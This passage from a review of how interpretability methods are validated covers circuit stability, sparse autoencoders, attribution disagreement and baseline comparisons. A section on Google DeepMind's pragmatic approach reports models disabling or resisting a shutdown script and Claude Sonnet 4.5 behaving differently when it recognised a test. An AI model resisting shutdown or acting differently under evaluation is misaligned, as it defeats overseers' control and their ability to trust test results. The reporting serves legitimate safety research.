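| Sum | Average activation | 28 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 28 |
| Sum | Activation on another input | 16 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 16 |
| Median | Activation on another input | 10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 3 |
| Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 14 |

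The second circuit lies entirely inside the first, so its overlap of 0.57 reflects only a difference in size. The third conflicts with the first, because the two share just three connections yet reproduce the model's answers about equally well. This is possible when the evidence fits more than one circuit. The fourth has twice the error of the others after a change in how the method removes activations. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that results can be sensitive to this kind of choice, but the table can't isolate the effect of the change because the circuit changed as well.

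Some of the instability is less worrying than the rest. On the name-choosing task, one pair of circuits in the same model had an overlap of only 0.07, or a single shared connection. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, and disagreement among failed circuits is weak evidence about the ones researchers would publish. The overlap measure also gives every connection equal weight, so a few important connections might recur in every run while minor ones vary. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

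### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds and sizes

Training an SAE starts from random numbers. If the features it finds are the model's own, SAEs trained from different starting numbers should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

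By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Unrelated directions in such large spaces almost never reach a similarity of 0.7, so these shares are far above chance, and the SAEs are finding some structure that does not depend on the seed. But across nine SAEs, on average about 35% of each one's features had no match in any of the other eight.

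Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. Someone looking for a particular concept in a single SAE might therefore miss it because of the random seed.

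Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reported much better agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Between SAEs of the same size trained on GPT-2 Small, 94% of features had a close match. They compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to share a match. Paulo and Belrose found that the matching rule made little difference in their own data, but the design of the SAE mattered. Older designs that penalise the total size of the activations were more stable than TopK. Larger SAEs agreed less, and longer training improved agreement. However, choosing a design on stability alone would be a mistake, because TopK recovered the most true features in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues.

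Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. They called a feature in the larger SAE novel if no feature in the smaller one had a similarity of 0.7 or more. Lin and Liu put the share of novel features at about a third, but for the smallest pair, with 768 and 1,536 features, it was 43% (657 features). One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure". On inputs where this feature was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one, so the smaller one was missing information. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

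Some of a larger SAE's features combine features of a smaller one, so a larger SAE doesn't just add features the smaller one missed. If a small SAE has separate features for "blue" and "square", a larger one may learn "blue square", which lets it describe a blue square with one active feature instead of two. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's feature directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the parts only partly reconstruct the original features.

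Two image classifiers trained from different seeds also have different weights, but this isn't a problem because their builders make claims only about the labels. SAEs with different features may likewise reconstruct activations equally well. The differences matter when someone claims to have listed the features a model really uses. Both teams conclude that an SAE is one useful way to divide up the activations and that researchers should not expect it to be the only one.

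### When two attribution methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use feature attribution. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently, or differed on whether a feature such as a past bankruptcy counted for or against a loan. They did not mind differences in raw scores, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

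Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures and applied them to six attribution methods on tables, text and images. The simplest measure is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to be in the same positions. On news articles, with k = 11, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, partly because the dataset has only seven features. The researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and random lists would agree on about 71% on average.

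For images, agreement between methods ranged from strong to almost none. LIME and a version of SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches of an image. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. On the tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed. Suppose a defendant has no prior offences, and one offence would sharply raise the predicted risk. The gradient for prior offences is large, while gradient × input is zero because the input is zero. Both numbers are correct, and Bordt and colleagues would expect them to differ.

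In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. In 33% of cases they preferred a method because of its theory or publication date, and in 32% they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. As in the example of the dog and the leash, an explanation that matches intuition may not show what the model actually used.

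Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or gave no way to resolve disagreements. This figure comes from the 14 participants who had met the problem in their own work. Seven had personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm, five had no clear method, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 60% to 96%, but even the lower figure would mean that most users lack a principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

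*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with developers controlling how much disagreement remains. This would spare users some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are faithful, since two methods can agree on a wrong answer. The model being explained would also differ from the one that ordinary training produces.

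### Two accounts of how a network combines permutations

Research on how small neural networks combine permutations is an unusually clear case of conflicting findings in mechanistic interpretability. A permutation is a reordering of objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Several research teams trained networks to take two permutations, a and b, and output the single permutation, ab, that has the same effect as applying both. The networks learned the task almost perfectly, so researchers could not tell from their accuracy how they did it.

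Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks multiply matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation g by a matrix ρ(g), in such a way that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. On this account, the network:

1. looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b);
2. multiplies them to get ρ(ab);
3. scores each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, which is largest when c = ab.

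As evidence, Chughtai and colleagues showed that two patterns predicted by this theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. They also reported finding the matrices in the weights and activations, and showed that deleting the parts that should be essential if the theory is right destroyed performance.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that send object 1 to position 5. In their example, permutations a and b each contribute 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron, and the contributions cancel if and only if ab sends object 1 to position 5. There are 25 such combinations of object and position, and together they identify the answer.

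Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, apart from a simple matrix that records only whether a permutation is odd or even. They argued that the rest of the earlier evidence also fitted their theory, as the match in output scores illustrates. The trace of an ordinary permutation matrix is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place. For abc⁻¹, this equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same position, which is also the number of these cosets that contain both. The main matrix representation in Chughtai and colleagues' network has a trace one lower. A network that multiplied matrices and one that counted shared cosets could therefore rank answers in the same order.

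Besides measuring correlations, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks to test their theory's predictions. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution cut accuracy to 0%, while reversing both signs left it at 100%. When they replaced the neurons' activation function with the absolute value, the networks' loss fell further, as the theory predicted. These look like demanding tests, but nobody had yet tried them on a network that worked some other way.

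In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took the interventions used to test the coset explanation and repeated them on a network for which that explanation could not hold. The results went in the same direction, so passing these tests was weak evidence for the explanation, even though failing them could have refuted it.

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine. In the most common case, the network stores five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each permutation shuffles these points. The shuffling can be written as matrices, which accounts for what Chughtai and colleagues saw. Many permutations move a given point to the same place, which produces the cosets. The new account also explains why networks in the earlier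 results learned one four-dimensional representation more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 5² = 25 neurons and the other 10² = 100.

To test the explanation, they used it to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much it prefers the right answer to any other.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
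4. Count the inputs for which the preference is larger than the possible difference.

The real network must be right on those inputs. A good explanation should give a high lower limit on accuracy and take less time than trying every input. Across 100 networks, trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave limits near zero for about half. The coset explanation gave a limit of zero for every network.

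Wu and colleagues point out that a limit of zero does not refute an explanation, because they may have translated the explanation into a proof too pessimistically. High limits are strong evidence for an explanation. The method also exposed gaps in the new theory, since many of the networks with poor limits departed from its description in ways the researchers could identify. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks. This is a modest result for one of the simplest tasks in the field, but it is much better supported than either of the two earlier claims.

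Lan and colleagues use this dispute to argue for standard audits, saying that the two original studies could not be compared because of their methods. This seems wrong, since Stander and colleagues deliberately copied the earlier set-up, and Wu and colleagues could compare the two theories on the same kind of network. Both theories were incomplete, and it took new mathematics to show how they fitted together. The dispute also shows the field correcting itself in less than two years.

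### A retest of single neurons

Many researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed hard to interpret, often responding to several unrelated things. In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this belief in two posts, which *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises and discusses. Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, raised the loss by just 2.9%. It also reports that most neurons fired in only one kind of context and for one reason, and that automatically written descriptions predicted when neurons would fire.

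The pruning result shows that few neurons matter at any one moment, but not that anyone can explain what those neurons do. The descriptions are more relevant, but Heap and colleagues found that similar scores for SAE features could be nearly as high in random networks, so a random-network control would be useful here too. testingthewaters is mainly unsure which texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes checking whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

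Goodfire's claim is plausible given other results, such as the MIB benchmark's finding that SAE features were generally no better than neurons for locating variables. If the claim holds up on unusual texts, researchers will have spent years working around a problem that was smaller than they thought.

### Who does the rerunning

Few people are rewarded for repeating someone else's experiment, so several groups want to organise or automate the work. According to Lan and colleagues, Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of studies in mechanistic interpretability and AI safety. Others are building AI agents to run replications. Interpretability suits agents because most experiments need only a model and computing time. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on one such system, Tan argues that agents can already run the experiments and that the bottleneck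 is now reviewing and trusting the results.

The system, MechEvalAgent, takes a research agent's plan, code and findings and checks three things:

- **Coherence:** whether the code carries out the plan.
- **Reproducibility:** whether another agent can rerun or rewrite the code and get the same findings.
- **Generalizability:** whether the findings help an agent predict what happens in a new setting.

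Tan's examples suggest the coherence check is badly needed. One agent "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on its own list, without running the model. Others claimed to have switched components off, but their code had not done so. Generalizability is harder to judge, because even human reviewers disagree about whether a finding should carry over to other tasks, other models or only similar contexts. Tan also says the team does not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. Planting known errors in sound studies and counting how many it finds would be a natural start.

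Automation would help most with false or careless reports. It would have helped less in the permutation dispute, because an agent that reran Stander and colleagues' interventions would presumably have got the same numbers. The weakness was in how well those numbers could distinguish a true theory from a false one, and Wu and colleagues found it by running the tests on a network where the theory was false.

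Lan and colleagues want a public platform for checks that rarely become papers, including failed replications, partial results and small corrections. Reviewing would continue after publication, and researchers would have a visible record of their reviews and replications. The platform would also link each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Suppose a paper claims that a network multiplies matrices, which assumes that the matrices are present in its weights. If another group failed to find them there, everyone following the claim would get a warning.

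Over time, users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, such as testing a method on scrambled models or reporting unfavourable cases. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist may give a study "a false sense of rigor". They want guidelines to set minimum requirements, remain open to revision and serve as only one part of an evaluation. The audit system is still a proposal and depends on volunteers they have not yet recruited, and they say nobody should rely on it until researchers have tested it in practice. They cite reporting standards in biology and grading systems in medicine as precedents, but researchers in those fields had agreed on more of their methods before they wrote the rules.

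Research on predictive models already has rules of this kind. In 2019, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a reproducibility checklist and a policy that encourages authors to release their code. The checklist covers topics including data, training settings and error bars. It also applies to papers on explanation, so both kinds of research face the same formal rules at NeurIPS.

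The rules do more for prediction because another group can recompute a paper's central claim, such as 91% accuracy, by running its code. The number can still mislead, since a model with leaked answers will score just as well the second time, but shared code at least lets others look for the leak. If a paper reports a circuit, rerunning the code recovers the same list of connections without showing whether the list is right. Testing that means changing the sentences, the settings or the model, which the checklist does not require. The stability report that Méloux and colleagues recommend would be easy to add, because it needs no known correct answer and mainly takes computing time.

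## Tests of practical use against simple alternatives

Suppose a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays has learned to rely on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. Nobody knows what the ideal explanation of this model would look like, but an engineer who inspects it before release will either find the flaw or miss it. Researchers can therefore give engineers an explanation and count how many find the flaw, without first defining "rely on." They also need to compare that count with the results of engineers who have no explanation or use a simpler tool, because those engineers might find the flaw just as often.

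### Flaws that nobody has mentioned

In 2016 LIME's inventors used it to show that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. They knew what to look for because they had chosen training photographs in which the wolves stood in snow. Engineers usually don't know what to look for, and Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested that harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

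The researchers deliberately trained flawed models that relied on irrelevant cues. In a set of hand X-rays used to estimate children's ages, they added a hospital tag to every image from the pre-puberty group. For other models, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on its cue, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. If more than 85% switched to the cue's class, the model counted as flawed. To count as sound, a model had to switch fewer than 10% of the images for every cue.

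When a tag was present, the heat maps marked it. Plain gradient maps of the flawed model had a similarity of 0.65 to an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero. But the sound model's maps of tagged images scored 0.56, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence of a flaw. On images without a tag, the two models' maps had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. The maps therefore differed, but an engineer with only one model has no sound copy to compare it with.

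The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
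|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues rightly conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject the flawed model conclusively, but their results are somewhat more favorable to explanations than their title suggests. Without a warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 for the sound model to 3, the middle of the scale, for the flawed one, while predictions alone left both at 4. That drop might prompt a second look, but it would not stop a release. The training images had no effect. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same question with a score meant to be comparable across all types of explanation, and its subtitle states more optimistically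 that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown cues.

Tests of practical use often leave out simple alternatives. In 2021, Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen compared heat maps with a simple alternative, showing people similar training images. Adebayo and colleagues report that the study found heat maps helped people no more than the similar images did.

### A placebo for explanations

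Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, object to comparing an explanation with no explanation, because any extra message might make people feel better informed or pay closer attention, whatever its content. They therefore added a placebo, like the sugar pill in a drug trial.

Their participants were online workers solving chess puzzles. During practice, a wrong move brought up the computer's recommended move. One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw a placebo, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. A third saw something useful, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three then looked for the computer's preferred move in new puzzles without help. This resembles forward simulation, although in these puzzles the computer's choice is also the correct move. The score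 for each puzzle was

1 / √(moves × seconds),

so a player who solved it in the minimum two moves and 30 seconds got 0.129.

| Explanation | Average score in practice | Average score in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations. A researcher who looked only at practice results and had no placebo group could easily have credited a similar gain to the content of an explanation. On the test, the group given useful explanations did significantly better than the placebo group, but its lead over the group without explanations was not significant.

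The placebo group performed worst in the test, so outperforming a placebo is not always harder than outperforming no explanation. A placebo is still the stronger control because it keeps everything except the content the same, including the interruption, the extra reading and the impression that the computer is being helpful. A good study needs both comparisons, because if an explanation outperforms the placebo but not the absence of an explanation, the placebo may have been a harmful distraction.

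Shymanski and colleagues claim in their abstract that most explanations will increase satisfaction regardless of quality, but satisfaction did not differ significantly between any of the groups. They also treat the lack of a difference between placebo and useful explanations as support for their prediction that people like both equally. With about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. They dropped 163 of 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, though they kept about 56% in every group, so the filter probably didn't favour any group.

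In the chess study, people who got useful explanations went on to play better, but they did not rate the explanations as more explanatory than placebos. In an earlier small study by Eiband and colleagues, placebos in a nutrition app raised trust about as much as real explanations. Questionnaires are therefore poor evidence that an explanation informs anyone. The chess study doesn't support any particular explanation method, because the researchers wrote the explanations by hand.

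A suitable placebo for a heat map would be a map in the same colours, either computed from a scrambled network or made for another photograph. If people still did better with the real map, they would have to be using something specific to the model or the image. The scrambled map would then be a baseline for testing whether heat maps help people, as well as for testing the method that produces them.

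### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Explanations can be useful even when no person reads them. If an SAE splits a model's activations into concepts, a classifier built from a few SAE features should learn from fewer examples and be harder to mislead. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or a sentence is grammatical.

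For each task, they ranked SAE features by how much their average activation differed between "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 features. They compared these classifiers with five standard ones trained on the language model's raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

They imitated a practitioner choosing a tool. They tuned every method, chose the one with the best validation score and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the procedure. If they had picked the best of many SAE probes by test score instead, luck alone could have made SAEs look good.

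With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no meaningful advantage when data were scarce or classes were imbalanced. Where wrong training labels or unfamiliar test data made validation scores unreliable, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better overall. One feature shows how this can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after the researchers translated the text into French. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would not have revealed that the feature was tied to English.

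An earlier Anthropic study, which used a single dataset, found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues also produced an apparent advantage by giving the SAE probe information from the whole text while giving the other probes only the activations at the last token.

| Tokens available to the SAE probe | Tokens available to the baselines | Tasks won by the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
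| Last | Last | 2.2% |
| All | Last | 19.6% |
| Last or all | Last or all | 8.7% |

One, nine and four wins in 46 tasks would give these percentages, so a few tasks probably account for the swing. But a less careful team might have published only the middle row. The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to inspect data. With one feature they seemed to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and with another they noticed that AI-written texts in a different dataset tended to end in a full stop. Ordinary logistic regression also revealed both problems.

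The grammar feature's one clear success was on the sentences with wrong labels, where it beat logistic regression by a considerable margin. Since the two were about equally accurate over the whole test set, the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

SAE features could be the model's true features even if they perform worse than a baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even true features might help a classifier only a little, because logistic regression on raw activations already classifies well.

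### Steering, and a partial rebuttal

Another practical use is steering, which means changing a model's activations to make it write about a chosen concept. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared how well SAEs and simpler methods steer models and detect concepts. For each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE features. A language model wrote the example texts. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

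The simplest of these is difference in means. It takes the average activation on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. Projecting activations onto the resulting direction detects the concept, and adding the direction to them steers the model towards it. For steering, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer graded zero on any of them scores zero overall.

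| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

SAEs lost on both tasks, but for different reasons. In detection, most of the gap disappeared once the researchers chose the feature using labelled examples instead of its published description, so the descriptions were a large part of the problem. Counting words, which ignores the model's activations, did almost as well. Doing well at detection is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model. In steering, choosing a better detector did not help.

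Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train language models to follow prompts. It is also what a user would try first. The comparison is fair if the goal is only to get a text about baseball.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) qualify the steering figures in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that bad labels had held SAEs back there too. They relabelled features using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users attach tags such as "baseball". They gave a feature a tag if it was active mainly on posts with that tag. They then discarded rare tags and features that seemed to have little effect on the output, kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, but prompting remained ahead.

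The best evidence comes from layer 17 of the model, which was not used to develop the method. Removing the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference. Features chosen for when they were active could therefore steer the model, which a correlation alone does not guarantee.

The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. The LoRA score is an average over AxBench's own concepts, while the SAE scores come from concepts picked because a feature matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests they were easier. Someone would have to run LoRA and difference in means on the same tags to settle the matter. The paper's title says that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but its results support the narrower claim that Wu and colleagues had underestimated what well-labelled features can do.

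### DeepMind's change of course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and published negative results in March 2025. The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make models forget selected knowledge also went poorly. The team cut back its SAE research. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was also the senior author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so the two sets of findings are not independent.

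In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team blames its slow progress on how it measured success. It had tried to lower reconstruction error for a given number of active features without knowing what a lower error would make possible. It now wants researchers to choose a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. It also wants them to try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop new ones only when those fail. The team aims to drop a research direction if it shows no promise after about two weeks.

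In one of its examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction came first. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they investigated no further. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

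In a second example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

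Google DeepMind still considers SAEs useful for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. For a concept that researchers can already name, it recommends building a labelled dataset instead. This advice fits the results of Kantamneni and colleagues and AxBench, where the concepts were fixed in advance. Those tests do not measure discovery, where SAEs would have the most to offer.

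### What a task score leaves out

A method can score well on a proxy task without having the ability the task is meant to test. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without writing them. The Sonnet result has a similar weakness. If the subtracted direction also contained something related to misbehaviour, removing it might have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The team doubts this but calls it an important possibility to check.

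Another objection comes from *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post. It argues that interpretability methods have overhead that black-box methods avoid, so under the rule, the work that survives is whatever beat the baseline, "not whatever produced understanding". This is a fair objection to using performance as the only measure. But Google DeepMind also accepts tasks that test understanding, such as predicting how a small change to a prompt will alter the model's behaviour, and mentions auditing games, in which researchers try to uncover a goal that others have trained into a model. A wrong account of the model should fail such tests at least some of the time.

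Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, defends work that has no immediate use. Potts, who co-authored AxBench, notes that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. Examples like these are easy to find because people remember the fields that became useful. The argument would be stronger with a rough estimate of how many neglected fields never did. Potts also wants interpretability to produce more concrete improvements to models, and concedes that it has had no clear success in AI safety.

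Google DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but disagrees internally about how many. It argues that the field already has too much curiosity-driven work because researchers enjoy it, but says it is hard to tell how crowded the most ambitious projects are. Two weeks is also very short for a new theory, since the dispute over how networks combine permutations took more than a year to sort out.

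Comparing a method with baselines shows whether a simpler tool would do the job, but not whether the method's success depends on what it is supposed to have learned. For example, Korznikov and colleagues kept some SAEs close to their random starting directions, and these did about as well as fully trained SAEs at causal editing. If such an SAE also beat every simpler editing method, it would be a useful tool, but its score would not show that it had found the model's own features. When researchers treat the result of a usefulness test as evidence about the model, they therefore need a null model as well as a baseline.

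The study by Kantamneni and colleagues comes close to the norm for predictive models because it uses separate data for choosing a method and for scoring it. Google DeepMind's looser rule lets researchers choose a proxy task after an exploratory project, to fit what they have found, whereas the organiser of a common task fixes the test before anyone competes. Researchers who follow DeepMind's rule can therefore pick a test they expect to pass. Fresh data would help, and so would a task set by someone else.

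Practical tests also measure an explanation's accuracy less directly than test scores measure a classifier's. If a classifier gets 91% of new photographs right, that figure measures exactly what its builders claim for it. When an explanation helps an engineer find a hospital tag, the success shows that the explanation was useful, but a partly wrong explanation could have helped in the same way. A true explanation can also do worse than a prompt on the same task.

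## Theory: when the evidence fits several explanations

Further work resolved much of the dispute over how networks combine permutations, and better experiments may settle most similar disputes. But sometimes the evidence would look the same whichever explanation was right, so collecting more would not help. In those cases, explanations are harder to validate than predictions because of the problem itself, not because of researchers' habits.

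### Defining the task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also proposed the test against null models, defines an interpretability task by three choices:

- a distribution μ over questions about the network, such as "what does it output if we set this neuron to zero?";
- a set ℰ of allowed explanations, such as circuits or linear probes;
- an error measure D, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's real one.

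An explanation e is then a simpler model that stands in for the network N. Its expected error is

L(e) = E[D(q(N), Sₑ(q))], with q drawn from μ,

where q(N) is the true answer to question q and Sₑ(q) is the answer that follows from e. This has the same form as the expected error R(f) of a classifier, with questions in place of photographs and the network's behaviour in place of labels. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ has the lowest expected error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

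Familiar scores fit this definition. In the variable track of the MIB benchmark, for example, the questions are swaps of activations between two inputs, and D is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The benchmark's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is 1 − L(e). More data gives a better estimate of L(e) but can't break a tie between two explanations with equal true errors.

### Two pathways to one output

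Suppose an input X is either 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either component alone would be enough to produce it. There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To run a circuit, a researcher sets every component outside it to 0.

If we compare only outputs on ordinary inputs, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all match the network perfectly. For {A}, B is set to 0, so the output equals A, which equals X. The same reasoning applies to {B}, and {A, B} removes nothing. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so its error is the probability that X is 1.

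Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B}, the only complete description, and leaves {A} and {B} tied. No other general preference can separate them, because exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged.

A researcher can also force A or B to a fixed value and observe the output. The table gives the output of the full network and of each circuit. Changes to components outside a circuit don't affect that circuit's output.

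| Question | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X | 0 |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 0 |
| Force A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X | 0 |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Force B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X | 0 |
| Expected error | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |

The errors are calculated with X equal to 1 half the time and all five questions weighted equally. {A} goes wrong when someone forces B to 1, because it doesn't include B, and when someone forces A to 0, because it has no backup. Only {A, B} answers all five questions correctly, so the task is now identifiable.

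As long as some allowed explanation is perfect, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. But this example was easy because we knew where the second pathway was. In a large network, components may back each other up on some inputs and not on others, and finding the interventions that reveal these backups is an unsolved problem. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the tie, for example as "either A or B is enough", instead of picking one circuit.

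### Counting the explanations of very small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such ties in a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

Researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each circuit by labelling every neuron with a logic gate that matched its activations. They counted 45,543 consistent labellings across all the circuits, an average of about 536 per circuit.

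They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and searching for each in the network. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether the first input is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. The search found 159 placements with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

The figure of 45,543 sounds worse than it is, because the number of possible explanations multiplies with each choice. Six neurons with three possible labels each allow 729 combinations. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. The perfect fit of two different algorithms is more troubling, because both had passed tests with interventions, the kind of evidence that decided between {A} and {B}.

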